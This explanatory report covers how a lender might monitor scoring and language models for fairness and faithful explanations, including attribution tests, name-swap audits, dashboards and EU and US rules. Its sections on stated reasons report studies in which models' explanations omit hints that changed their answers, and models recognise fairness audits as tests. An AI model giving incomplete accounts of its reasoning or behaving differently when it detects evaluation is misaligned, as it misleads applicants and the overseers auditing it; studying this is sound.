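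A preference for the first word may come from the model rather than the method. Even a model trained on random labels can produce scores that depend on the first word, and a faithful attribution should show that. Kamp and colleagues therefore compared six methods on the same models. The methods showed different patterns, so the model could not be the only source of bias. The method that differed most from the others was also the most biased, which suggests that an operator should be suspicious of an outlier. The majority can still be wrong, since several methods can share a flaw.

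### What can run on live decisions

Retraining and randomisation test the explanation software, so the lender needs to run them only when it installs or updates something. It can run comprehensiveness and sufficiency on live decisions, because each requires one extra run of the model per denial. At 3,000 denials a month, the two tests add 6,000 runs, fewer than the 10,000 needed to score the applications.

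The lender could also compare each notice with all the others it might have sent. With 20 inputs there are 190 possible pairs of reasons, so finding the most comprehensive pair for all the denials takes 570,000 runs. At a thousandth of a second per run, that takes less than ten minutes. With four reasons there are 4,845 combinations, and it takes about four hours. Under the CFPB's interpretation, lenders have 30 days from a complete application to notify the applicant, so there is time to correct a bad notice before sending it.

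If each run took a second, checking every four-reason notice would take more than five months. A lender with a model that slow could test a random sample instead. If 15 out of 300 sampled notices failed, it could estimate that 5 per cent of all notices fail, give or take 2.5 percentage points. The infidelity of one explanation is also an average, so the lender can estimate it from a random sample of changes.

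The most serious problem with these tests is that the altered applications may not resemble real ones. Suppose an applicant with a ten-year credit history has missed nine monthly payments on their only loan. If the lender changes only the length of the history, to six months, the altered application describes someone who missed nine monthly payments in six months, which is impossible. The training data contained nobody like that, so the model's score could be almost anything, and the lender might mistake an arbitrary number for evidence about whether its notice is faithful.

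Resetting related inputs together helps. The Wells Fargo procedure groups several measures of credit history into one factor, and Yeh and colleagues remove whole squares from images because a single missing pixel can be inferred from its neighbours. Conditioning, which draws replacement values from matching real applicants, also helps, but it can assign importance to inputs the model ignores. A test that fills in missing inputs the same way as the explanation software shares the software's assumptions, so it will not reveal when they are wrong.

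Updates are a good reason to repeat these tests, even when nothing else seems to have changed. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained a language model to predict which human rights violations were alleged in cases before the European Court of Human Rights. They then added a training penalty meant to reduce stereotyping. Across five training runs, accuracy and the measured gaps between groups stayed about the same, but the sufficiency of SHAP explanations got worse every time. The same happened when they shuffled the word pairs the penalty relied on, so the penalty's content was not the cause. An operator that monitored only accuracy and fairness would have missed the decline. The result also shows that a change in explanation quality is not a reliable sign of a change in fairness.

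### Using a model that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. She reasoned that an explanation of an opaque model cannot be completely faithful, because one that matched the model in every case could replace it. She also disputed the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful data. On the Florida records behind the COMPAS dispute, a short list of rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS did.

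The lender could avoid much of the trouble described above by using a scorecard that adds up points. If each factor's effect on the log-odds doesn't depend on the other factors, the tests no longer conflict. For a given reference and number of reasons, the notice with the highest comprehensiveness also has the lowest sufficiency, and the factors' own effects have an infidelity of zero. The CFPB's example methods apply directly because every factor has its own score, but the lender would still have to choose a reference.

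One reply to Rudin's argument is that an explanation of a single decision doesn't have to reproduce the whole model. "With a typical credit history, this applicant would have scored 0.15" is exactly true, however complicated the model is. Rudin's argument is stronger against a simple summary meant to describe an opaque model in general.

Interpretable models may also miss real patterns. If a short credit history and high utilisation are risky only together, a scorecard that adds up separate points will misjudge people who have just one of them. The lender could add a line for having both and keep the scorecard readable, but it would again have to decide whether to name one factor, the other or the combination. With hundreds of such lines, few people could follow the scorecard.

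A readable model is much harder to build for text and images, because a single word or pixel means little on its own. DeYoung and colleagues describe a compromise in which one part of a system selects some of the text and another part makes the prediction from that selection alone. They call the selection a faithful explanation by construction, since the second part never receives the rest. However, the selection does not explain why the first part chose those words. The first part could in principle learn to pass on a comma for one answer and a full stop for the other. The second part could then make the prediction from the punctuation mark, but a reader could not learn the reasons for the prediction from it.

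A readable model can still be unfair, but Rudin's proposal suits the lender well because the lender uses only four inputs, each with a clear meaning. The lender could fit a scorecard to the past loans used to train its current model, then compare the two models' accuracy on loans not used to train either. If the scorecard is nearly as accurate, the lender has little reason to keep a model whose notices it must test every month.

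## Language models whose decisions and reasons are text

Some loan applicants attach a letter explaining their missed payments, which a scoring model with four inputs cannot read. Suppose the lender gives these letters to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that answers requests in writing. For each letter, the model writes a recommendation and the reasons for it. The lender also offers the model to customers as a chatbot.

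Most of the checks described so far are designed for a table of inputs, but a letter has no debt field for the lender to reset. Its author may mention debt in several places, and a name, a street or a turn of phrase may hint at the author's race even though nobody recorded it. The lender can still compare approval rates between groups when the model approves or rejects applications. But if a customer asks the chatbot how to pay off a credit card, no later event like a repayment shows whether the answer was right, so people or another model have to judge its quality. The same question may also get a different answer the next day, because language models usually choose their words partly at random.

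### Paired requests

Auditors can test a language model for bias without outcome data by sending it the same request twice and changing only the name. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan used a similar method to test employers in a 2004 experiment. They sent out thousands of fictitious job applications, and those with white-sounding names got 50 per cent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

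Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) applied the method to OpenAI's ChatGPT in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*. They collected 1.1 million opening messages from real chats and had six OpenAI models answer such messages as if they came from users with different names. They left out the rest of each chat because a user's later messages depend on the earlier answers. One of the six models, GPT-4o, also judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype.

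Some pairs will look like stereotypes by chance. One request asked for project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose the chatbot suggests education projects to 60 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men. In 36 per cent of random pairs, the woman gets education and the man engineering. In 16 per cent, it is the other way round. The study subtracts one from the other:

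net rate = rate of stereotyped pairs − rate of reversed pairs

Here the net rate is 20 per cent, the difference between 60 and 40. If both sexes had a 50 per cent chance of each answer, a quarter of all pairs would still look like stereotypes, but the net rate would be zero.

On random English chats, the net rate for gender was below 0.1 per cent for every model. The rate was higher on open-ended tasks. When users asked for a story, the rate was above 2 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, and below 1 per cent for the others. Rates were roughly 3 to 12 times as high before reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards preferred answers. The study found no significant differences in the quality of answers, such as their accuracy. For GPT-4o-mini, rates were about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's stored memory as when it came from a profile the user had written,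 so the way a test supplies the name affects the result.

OpenAI still uses a version of this test. Its 2026 safety report on GPT-5.5 describes more than 600 prompts, chosen because they had produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o-mini. The company considers them about ten times as hard as ordinary traffic, so it divides the measured rate by ten. After this adjustment, GPT-5.4 scored 0.0088 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.0112, where lower is better. The 27 per cent increase is within the margin of error. The choice of prompts is a bigger worry, because prompts that exposed bias in GPT-4o-mini may not expose it in a newer model.

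### Errors that a grading model adds

When Eloundou and colleagues first told GPT-4o which group had received each answer, it labeled nearly every difference a harmful stereotype. It often did the same after they swapped the groups, contradicting its earlier judgment. They fixed this by hiding who received which answer and asking GPT-4o which answer a stereotype would assign to each group. They also showed it each pair in both orders and averaged the results, because the order can affect its choice.

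They then compared the grader with human raters on small samples, of 50 pairs in the case of gender.

| Names compared | Correlation with human ratings | Agreement on direction |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian and white | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black and white | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic and white | 0.34 | 42% |

The study generally found lower rates of racial stereotypes than of gender stereotypes, but these figures make the racial result much less certain. Eloundou and colleagues concluded that graders from other companies did not agree substantially better with people, but the largest Llama model they tried was an exception, reaching 0.69 for Hispanic and white names.

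Some grading errors distort the measured stereotype rate more than others. Suppose 2 per cent of pairs contain a real stereotype and none contains the reverse. A grader that catches half of the real ones and wrongly flags 3 per cent of pairs in each direction will report about 4 per cent stereotyped pairs and 3 per cent reversed ones. The difference, or net rate, is 1 per cent, which is half the true rate because the false alarms cancel out but the missed cases don't. If false alarms are more common in one direction, they bias the net rate too, and collecting more pairs won't correct it.

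A grader can also detect differences that nobody would notice. In one pair of answers about a grammar mistake, GPT-4o rated the first as using simpler language with 100 per cent confidence, while human raters slightly preferred the second. Over tens of thousands of pairs, such judgments can add up to a statistically significant difference between groups.

OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 still uses GPT-4o as the grader, which keeps scores comparable across models but also retains the grader's weaknesses. An operator that wants to change graders could have the old and new ones rate the same stored answers to see how much of any change in the score comes from the grader.

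### Names, wording and position

A language model may change its answer in response to any change in the text, including a changed name. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9 per cent of its answers. When they instead reworded one sentence without changing its meaning, the model changed 14.1 per cent. Without this comparison, the first figure would have looked like evidence of gender bias.

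They recommend comparing every swap with rewordings that alter about as much of the text. When they reanalysed a study that had found medical models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. The stricter method still detected a clear gender effect in a task where a model infers people's occupations from short biographies.

Counting changed answers can hide the direction of the changes. Suppose the lender's model changes 15 of every 100 recommendations when the lender rewords the letter, and the same number when it replaces a group A name with a group B name. Rewording turns about as many approvals into denials as denials into approvals. Changing the name turns 12 approvals into denials and only three denials into approvals, a net loss of nine loans. Only the effect of the name is discrimination, but the effect of rewording is still a serious fault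 because nobody should lose a loan because of how a letter is worded.

*EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of models that rank emergency patients by urgency, uses a closer control. It changes only the patient's gender in one version of each case, and in another replaces the name with a different one typical of the same gender and race. The second version shows how much a new name alone changes the model's output.

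Earlier audits of language models gave conflicting results on whether minority applicants gained or lost. One suggested explanation was that models favour them when rating applications one at a time and penalise them when ranking several side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested this with 40,726 hiring, lending and medical triage requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests.

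With extra data, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a ranking penalty in hiring as large as the biggest one in the earlier work, 0.067 places in a list of four. In lending, the smallest effect they could rule out was about twice that size, so a penalty as large as the earlier one might exist there. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 places, about twice the largest effect of race they measured, but the difference between the two was within the margin of error.

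Vohra and Ravikiran also found that the most obvious side-by-side test is useless. The models ranked four applications equal every time when only the names differed, and also when only a hobby differed. When the models were asked afterwards what the request was for, 89 per cent of their answers described it as a test of fairness or bias. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore mixed applications of different quality and rotated the names, so that each race appeared equally often at every quality level and in every position. Only 2 per cent of the models' answers then gave fairness as the purpose.

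*AgentFairBench* (2026), which supplied those applications, earlier found that 4 of 34 results remained significant after correction. It warns that the racial signal varies from name to name and is confounded with social class. A test of names can also miss bias that another cue would trigger. Across 14.8 million prompts, *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that different cues for the same group had only partly overlapping effects on models' answers. According to the summary in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), the size and direction of the measured bias varied with the cue. That paper also cites evidence that models make racist decisions based on dialect alone, a bias that an audit would miss if it only swapped names in standard English.

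### Estimating a gap from fewer requests

Sending tens of thousands of requests costs money, and an operator often has to send them again after updating its model. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of requests by choosing each one carefully. They estimate the gap between groups in how well a model ranks cases, using the same measure that Kopanitsa used for the sepsis model.

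The auditor records the model's scores on a small sample, then trains two small stand-in models to reproduce those scores closely. One is also trained to maximize the gap between groups, and the other to minimize it. If the stand-ins are flexible enough to imitate the real model, the true gap should lie between theirs. The auditor then queries the real model on the texts where the stand-ins disagree most, retrains them, and repeats the process until the range is narrow enough, taking its midpoint as the estimate.

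The next table compares this method with ordinary sampling that balances the groups, using two models. The first is a hate-speech classifier in which the researchers deliberately created a gap of about 0.14. The second is GPT-4.1-mini, which matched biographies to occupations and had a gap of 0.02 to 0.045.

| Model | Permitted error | Requests, chosen carefully | Requests, balanced sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
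| Hate-speech classifier | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate-speech classifier | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The saving was largest for the planted bias, at 41-fold, and much smaller for the commercial model. An error of 0.05 would be too large to be useful for GPT-4.1-mini because it exceeds the gap. The method also requires a pool of texts with known groups and correct answers, about 50,000 in each of these tests. It would reduce the lender's bill for requests, but it can't supply the outcomes of applicants who never got a loan.

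### Reasons that leave out the cue

A language model can explain its own decision, and the lender might be tempted to copy that explanation into the denial notice. Researchers test such explanations by inserting a cue that changes the model's answer and checking whether the explanation mentions the cue.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) reported an influential early test of whether models' explanations mention what influenced their answers. In one variant, the user's message suggested a wrong answer. In another, the researchers reordered the answers to the example questions so that the correct one was always option A. These cues lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36 percentage points. The models' explanations hardly ever mentioned the cues and instead gave plausible arguments for the wrong answers.

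In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They used six kinds of hint and counted only questions on which the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. *Lie to Me* (2026) uses the same six kinds on later reasoning models. In one, the model reads that a Stanford professor favours a wrong answer, and in another that it chose that answer itself in a previous conversation. *Lie to Me* warns that its hints are worded more explicitly than those in the 2025 study, which may make them both more influential and more likely to be mentioned. The rate at which a model mentions hints therefore applies only to the particular set of hints tested.

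Researchers disagree about what it shows when an explanation omits a hint. Yang and colleagues argue that these tests need a baseline for the same reason that name swaps do. For example, suppose 150 of 1,000 answers change to the suggested option when a hint is added, and 50 change to it when an irrelevant sentence of the same length is added instead. Only about 100 of the 150 changes are due to the hint. If the explanations for 60 of the changed answers mention the hint, the disclosure rate is 40 per cent. Among the answers changed because of the hint, the rate could be as high as 60 per cent.

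An explanation can also be incomplete without being false, since no short explanation can list every influence. Suppose the lender's model was already close to denying an application because of the applicant's debts, and a small cue, such as a name, changed the outcome. An explanation that cited only the debts could still give the main reason. But brevity doesn't justify omitting the influence the reader most needs to know about, and a denied applicant would want to know that a name had changed the outcome.

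Even when a model's written reasoning mentions a piece of information, it may not show whether that information influenced the answer. In one of OpenAI's tests on GPT-5.5, the prompt includes a patient's own diagnosis. In the cases that its staff examined, the model's reasoning discussed the diagnosis warily, raised the possibility that it was a trap, and did not cite it as evidence. Yet the model was more likely to give that diagnosis as its answer when the prompt included it. OpenAI classed this as a loss of faithfulness, which it could detect only by comparing many answers with and without the diagnosis.

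In a related test, the error came from the model that graded the reasoning. GPT-5.5's reasoning sometimes included an answer that the supplied evidence pointed to, but its final answer was different. The grader still marked the evidence as used, and instructions to work out the final answer first helped only a little.

What a monitor finds can also depend on whether it reads the model's reasoning or only the final answer. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) gave models details about the user along with programming problems. References to nationality were 21.6 percentage points less common in final answers than in the reasoning that preceded them. That doesn't show that nationality affected the code, but someone who read only the answers would have less reason to check. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) planted a reason in the model's reasoning,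 such as a claim that pseudo-scientific groups have misused Einstein's name, along with an instruction to leave Einstein out of the answer. It then tested whether the model admitted that this influenced its answer. It found that the planted text did influence answers, but that models didn't admit it.

These tests are a good reason not to treat a model's stated reasons as a complete list, but they provide little evidence about whether the reasons it does give are true. The lender can test those reasons by removing the cited facts from the letter and running the model again, as in the perturbation tests for scoring models, then comparing the result with that of harmless rewordings.

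### Attributions to features inside the model

Another approach examines the model's internal calculations instead of the text it writes. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a language model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers try to give each feature a meaning, such as "praise", usually by reading the texts that activate it most. Reading these texts shows when a feature is active, but not whether it affects the model's output.

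Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether attributions fill this gap. They used GPT-2 Small, a small language model with 124 million parameters, and 32,768 features from one of its layers. They trained a simple classifier on these features to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then used SHAP, integrated gradients and a related method to attribute the classifier's output to individual features. To check the attributions, they changed individual features inside GPT-2 and measured the effect on how strongly the model predicted the word "wonderful" over "awful".

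For the more complex of the two classifiers, the three methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the measured size of each feature's effect at only 0.20 to 0.28. Attributions averaged over many reviews did not reliably predict the effect's direction. An operator who took agreement between methods as a sign of faithfulness would have been misled. Part of the mismatch may come from the classifiers, since the attributions explain the classifiers while the interventions test GPT-2, which may use the features differently.

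The researchers also edited sentences so they knew which words had changed the sentiment. When they added an emotional clause, the attributions identified the features that had changed with a score of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted the emotional word, the score was 0.52. This would be a serious weakness for the lender if it also holds in larger models, because lenders often deny loans when something is missing, such as any mention of savings.

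### Language models built to be interpretable

Instead of explaining a finished model, developers can build one whose output splits into parts that people can read. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, present Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. They first compiled a list of more than 33,000 concepts and labelled over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text with them. They then put a layer of concepts between the main network and the step that chooses each word:

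score of a possible next word = sum of the contributions of the concepts + the contribution of everything else

The split is exact because this last step only adds. It therefore doesn't need the Shapley value, which the lender's scoring model needed because the effect of debt depended on credit history. Steerling-8B was also trained on texts with some of the words masked, so removing a sentence from a letter should be less likely to produce the kind of meaningless score that a scoring model can give for an impossible application.

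Rudin's argument that interpretability need not reduce accuracy was mainly about tabular data. For text, Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark results of similar open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Its concept layer contains 4 per cent of its parameters. In their experiments, the performance loss did not grow with model size, and larger models sent more of their predictions through the labelled concepts.

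An exact sum still leaves part of the decision unexplained. If the concept "financial hardship" contributes 2 points to the word "deny", that figure is correct by construction, but the concept may also respond to a dialect that was common in letters about hardship. The part of the network that activates the concepts is as opaque as any other. Some of each score also comes from the remainder, which has no readable labels. Each sum also explains only one word, but the lender's recommendation may depend on a judgment the model formed several sentences before it wrote "deny".

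## Dashboards, alarms and the people who respond

Many people who act on a monitor's results work from a dashboard and never see the monitor's code or logs. The dashboard is a screen of charts and coloured indicators that updates as new figures arrive. A typical fairness panel plots one line per group, marks the alarm limit and turns red when a line crosses it.

### What the user has to choose

Someone has to choose the groups, measure, window, limit and baseline before a panel can show anything. Suppose the lender opens its dashboard one month after the large employer closed. Group B's approval rate has fallen from 56 to 50 per cent, while group A's is still 68 per cent.

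| Panel | Figure | Alarm limit | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of approval rates, last month | 0.74 | Below 0.80 | Red |
| Ratio of approval rates, last six months | 0.81 | Below 0.80 | Green |
| Widening of the approval gap since the month before | 6 points | More than 5 points | Red |
| Gap in true positive rates, older loans with known outcomes | 0 points | More than 5 points | Green |

The arithmetic is right in every row. The bottom row is green only because the lender's log doesn't include outcomes for denied applicants. The panel that tracks the widening gap uses a rolling baseline, so it will turn green next month if group B's approval rate stays at 50 per cent.

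A colour also doesn't show how uncertain a figure is. A ratio of 0.79 turns the panel red whether group B had 250 or 12,000 applicants in the window. Rao and colleagues report that one participant at the NIST workshops called measuring and recording uncertainty "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored".

### Three commercial products

In Databricks, the user writes a condition that is true or false of each person, such as "age < 25". The product treats everyone who meets the condition as the protected group and compares them with everyone else. This can understate a gap when there are more than two groups. Suppose a lender approves 70 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of each of two others, all the same size. If the user compares one of the 50 per cent groups with everyone else, the measured gap is 10 points, although that group is 20 points behind the best-treated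 one.

DataRobot, which sells software for building and running models, has a chart that shows a separate fairness score for each value of a protected characteristic and another that plots the scores over time. DataRobot's *Fairness tab* says that fairness monitoring works only for binary classification, in which a model chooses between two outcomes. A lender whose model approves, denies or refers applicants to a loan officer could not use it directly. The lender could merge "refer" with "deny", but would then miss a change from referrals to denials within one group. To compare true positive rates or precision, users must also give each prediction an identifier so that they can add its outcome later.

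Amazon closed SageMaker Model Monitor, the service that computes the ranking score for attributions, to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can keep using it, but Amazon plans no new features, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change*. The cloud consultancy Classmethod (2026) lists the same date for SageMaker Clarify, the companion service that calculates attributions. Amazon now directs customers to open-source programs that they run and adapt themselves.

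| | AWS replacement | Databricks | DataRobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups compared | Segments the user picks, such as age bands | Those who meet a condition and everyone else | Each value of a protected characteristic |
| Fairness figures | Approval rates, true and false positive rates, precision | Precision, false positive rates, equal opportunity, rates of predicted outcomes | Several, including true positive rates and precision |
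| Models covered | Classification | Classification | Binary classification only |
| Who sets the fairness limit | The user | The user | The user |

The Amazon programs come with default limits for drift and accuracy, which are worth checking. One program raises an alarm when more than 30 per cent of inputs drift, while another uses a limit of 5 per cent. The lender's model has four inputs, so a broken income feed would change 25 per cent of them and set off an alarm only in the second program.

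The preset lower limit for accuracy is 80 per cent. Of the lender's 7,000 approved loans, 250 normally default, so 96 per cent of its approvals are right. In the recession, 500 default and accuracy is still 93 per cent. Defaults would have to reach 1,400 before accuracy fell to the limit.

AWS says the replacement also covers attribution drift. Its migration guide has instructions for replacing the monitoring of data quality, accuracy and bias, but not of attributions. New customers who want to track attributions will probably have to write that monitoring code themselves.

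### A fairness rule in one line

Users who need a measure that a product lacks have to program it, and mistakes are easy to make. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *FairMon*, present a free tool in which a user can write demographic parity as a single line:

trigger abs(a.prob(given: g) − a.prob(given: ¬g)) > ε

For the lender, a means that an applicant got a loan, and g and ¬g mean that the applicant does or does not belong to group B. The tool updates both groups' approval rates as decisions arrive and raises an alarm when they differ by more than ε. Rules that depend on outcomes take longer to write. For COMPAS, the tool has to wait up to two years for data on whether each defendant reoffended, but the new notation still cut the rule for true positive rates from 30 lines to 13.

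The rule above has no time window, so it uses every decision since monitoring began, which can delay an alarm. Suppose ε is 15 points, and the gap has been 12 points for a year when the employer closes and it widens to 18. The average over the whole history will not pass 15 for another year. If the user adds a one-month window to the rule, the alarm will come after about two weeks.

The tool can also steady each group's rate when data are scarce by pulling it towards a value the user supplies. This prevents the first few applicants from triggering an alarm. But if the user supplies the same value for both groups, the pull is stronger on group B, which has fewer applicants, and a real gap will at first look smaller than it is.

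Baumeister and colleagues tried the tool on decisions by Google Play, Google's app store, to remove or restrict content. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large platforms must file a statement of reasons for such decisions in a public database. For December 2025, the tool plotted the daily share of decisions that Google Play had made automatically in each language. The share stayed above 90 per cent for Italian and English. For German it varied widely, often falling below 80 per cent but coming close to 100 per cent at weekends.

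The weekend pattern suggests that reviewers of German content mostly work on weekdays. Baumeister and colleagues conclude that moderation quality may depend on a post's language and the day of the week. The data can't confirm this because they don't show which decisions were wrong. German speakers may have received more careful decisions on weekdays, or German content may have included more difficult cases.

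Slow downloads were a practical obstacle. Instagram files about 5.5 million records a day, and downloading one day's worth took 111 minutes. Filtering the records on the server first reduced this to eight minutes, because the tool then fetched only the 380,000 or so that a rule needed.

Baumeister and colleagues expect people without monitoring expertise to be able to write such rules. They demonstrate the tool on two data sets but do not test it with users.

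### How people read the displays

Research suggests that users may misunderstand attribution displays. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 more about two tools, one of them SHAP. The participants tended to trust the tools too much and to misuse them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Since the participants build models for a living, a loan officer or compliance manager would presumably find the charts at least as hard to understand.

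In interviews two years later, Krishna and colleagues similarly found that many data scientists settled disagreements between attribution methods by intuition. Neither team observed people responding to alarms from a deployed model, so the two studies are only indirect evidence about dashboards. Human factors made up a larger share of the comments in the NIST workshops than of the published literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that the subject may be underexplored.

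In the lender's chart of average absolute attributions, a long bar for debt means that debt changes scores a lot on average, but it might lower as many scores as it raises. A manager might misread the bar as "debt is why we deny people".

### After the alarm

Practitioners often have no plan for responding to an alarm. One workshop participant told NIST that it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Another asked whether there was a way to backtrack if harm arose. Databricks suggests that a model's owner send fairness alerts to an on-call person or team to investigate, but this doesn't settle who may change the model.

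The lender could settle that in advance. The table gives one possible division of authority.

| Response | When it fits | Main drawback | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | After every alarm | The model keeps making decisions meanwhile | Monitoring staff |
| Recalibrate | The ranking is sound but the probabilities are wrong | Needs outcomes, or an assumption about what changed | The model's owner |
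| Retrain | Inputs no longer predict repayment as they did | Outcomes take a year, and the new model needs testing | The owner and an independent reviewer |
| Roll back | The problem began with an update | The old model may be out of date | On-call engineer |
| Suspend | The harm is serious and the cause unknown | Somebody else has to make the decisions | A senior manager |

Investigators should check the most ordinary explanations first. If the income feed has started sending monthly figures, the lender should repair the feed. Retraining on the faulty figures would build the error into the next model, and rolling back to the old version would not help, because it uses the same feed. The lender should also rescore applicants it has already judged on bad data. A five-day fault would affect about 1,650 applications, and the log makes it possible to find them.

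Recalibration can be very simple. After the rival lender tightened its rules, the true odds rose by a factor of 2.25. The lender could multiply the odds behind each score by the same factor and keep its threshold of 0.20. Lowering the threshold to 0.10 and leaving the scores alone would give exactly the same decisions, but the notices and any prices that depend on the score would still use the wrong probabilities.

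The employer's closure is harder to correct because it changed the odds of default only in group B, by a factor of 1.5. An applicant from group B with a score of 0.16 now has a 22 per cent chance of default, which is above the threshold. A precise correction would require the lender to score two identical applicants differently because of their group, which US law forbids when the groups differ in race or sex. If the lender instead based the correction on the overall default rate, which rose from 22 to 23 per cent, it would multiply everybody's odds by 1.06. That applicant's score would rise only to 0.17, and scores in group A would rise although their odds of default had not changed. Adding an input such as recent job loss might work better, if the lender can show that it predicts default within both groups.

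Retraining is hard to time. A lender that waits for twelve months of outcomes will train its new model on loans made before the change. The retrained model also needs new fairness tests, because an update can widen a gap between groups, as one update did in the surgical records.

A lender can roll back quickly if it has kept the old model, its threshold and the settings of its explanation software. If it restores the model but not the explanation settings, its notices may compare applicants with the wrong reference.

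A lender that suspends its model needs another way to decide applications. If loan officers take over and spend half an hour on each application, handling 330 a day would take about 21 of them working full time. Their decisions may be no fairer than the model's, so the lender should log and measure those too. The cost of suspending a model gives managers a reason to wait for more evidence, so it helps to write down beforehand how bad a figure has to be to trigger suspension.

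Warnings can also come from the staff who work with a model. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts after nurses complained. Staff therefore need a way to reach whoever can stop the model.

### Monitoring duties in the European Union

In Europe, some of these responses will become legal duties. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places the strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess loan applications (Euronews, 2025). These systems must record events automatically. Providers, who develop or sell them, and deployers, who use them, must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. Banks can meet the monitoring duty through the internal controls that financial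 law already requires.

The six-month legal minimum for keeping logs is too short for the lender, which learns whether a loan was good only after twelve months. If it deleted each entry at six months, it could never compare a score with an outcome.

None of this binds the lender until 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date from 2 August 2026 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring. High-risk systems covered by EU product-safety laws have until 2 August 2028. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

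Providers must also have a plan for monitoring their systems after sale. This duty is in a different chapter of the Act from the requirements with the new dates, but it applies only to high-risk systems. The rules that classify those systems also start in December 2027, so the duty probably won't affect the lender before then. The European Commission had the power to impose a single template for the plan. It must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, which gives providers three months to use it before the classification rules start.

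Systems in service before a cut-off date are exempt until their design changes significantly. This could discourage a lender from replacing a model that its monitor has shown to be unfair, because the replacement would have to meet the full set of requirements. The regulation's explanation of the exemption does not make clear whether routine retraining counts as a design change.

The European Union now helps with monitoring by letting providers and deployers process sensitive data, such as race, to detect and correct bias if no other data would do. They must restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties and record why they needed it. They must also delete it once they have corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends first. The deletion requirement suits a single repair better than continuous monitoring. In Amsterdam the bias came back in the opposite direction after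 the city had corrected it, and a city that had deleted its data on nationality could not have noticed. The European Union also makes clear that this permission does not oblige deployers to look for bias.

### The American rule of April 2026

In the United States, by contrast, the CFPB removed the "effects test" from Regulation B in a final rule issued on 22 April 2026. The regulation implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending. Under the test, which the regulation had recognised since 1977, a neutral practice could be illegal if it disproportionately harmed a protected group and the lender could not justify it. The official commentary had noted that neutral factors in credit scoring systems could be challenged under it. The regulation now provides that the Act does not authorise liability for disparate impact, meaning unequal effects without intent.

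The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) drops the effects test because the text of the Act doesn't mention effects. The Supreme Court has allowed claims about effects under some other discrimination laws, partly because of their wording, but has never decided whether this Act allows them. The case for the old test rests largely on a 1976 Senate report, which stated that courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices.

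The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. Lenders still may not treat applicants differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* still lists notices of denial among the subjects Regulation B covers, along with limits on collecting protected information. Those limits may make it harder for an American lender than for a European one to get the group data its monitor needs.

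The rule changes the legal meaning of a red panel. Under the old test, a rejected applicant from group B could have challenged the model by citing the approval ratio of 0.74, and the lender would have had to justify the model. Now the disparity alone does not break the federal lending rule, although it may still lead an investigator to ask whether the lender deliberately used group membership or a stand-in for it.

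The answer also depends on the type of loan. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims, so mortgage lenders can still face them. The biggest changes are likely in credit cards, personal loans and some car and business loans, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), a legal blog article. It adds that the rule doesn't affect state laws that recognise disparate impact, such as New Jersey's. A lender that dropped its fairness monitor because of the federal rule could therefore still face a claim under state law.

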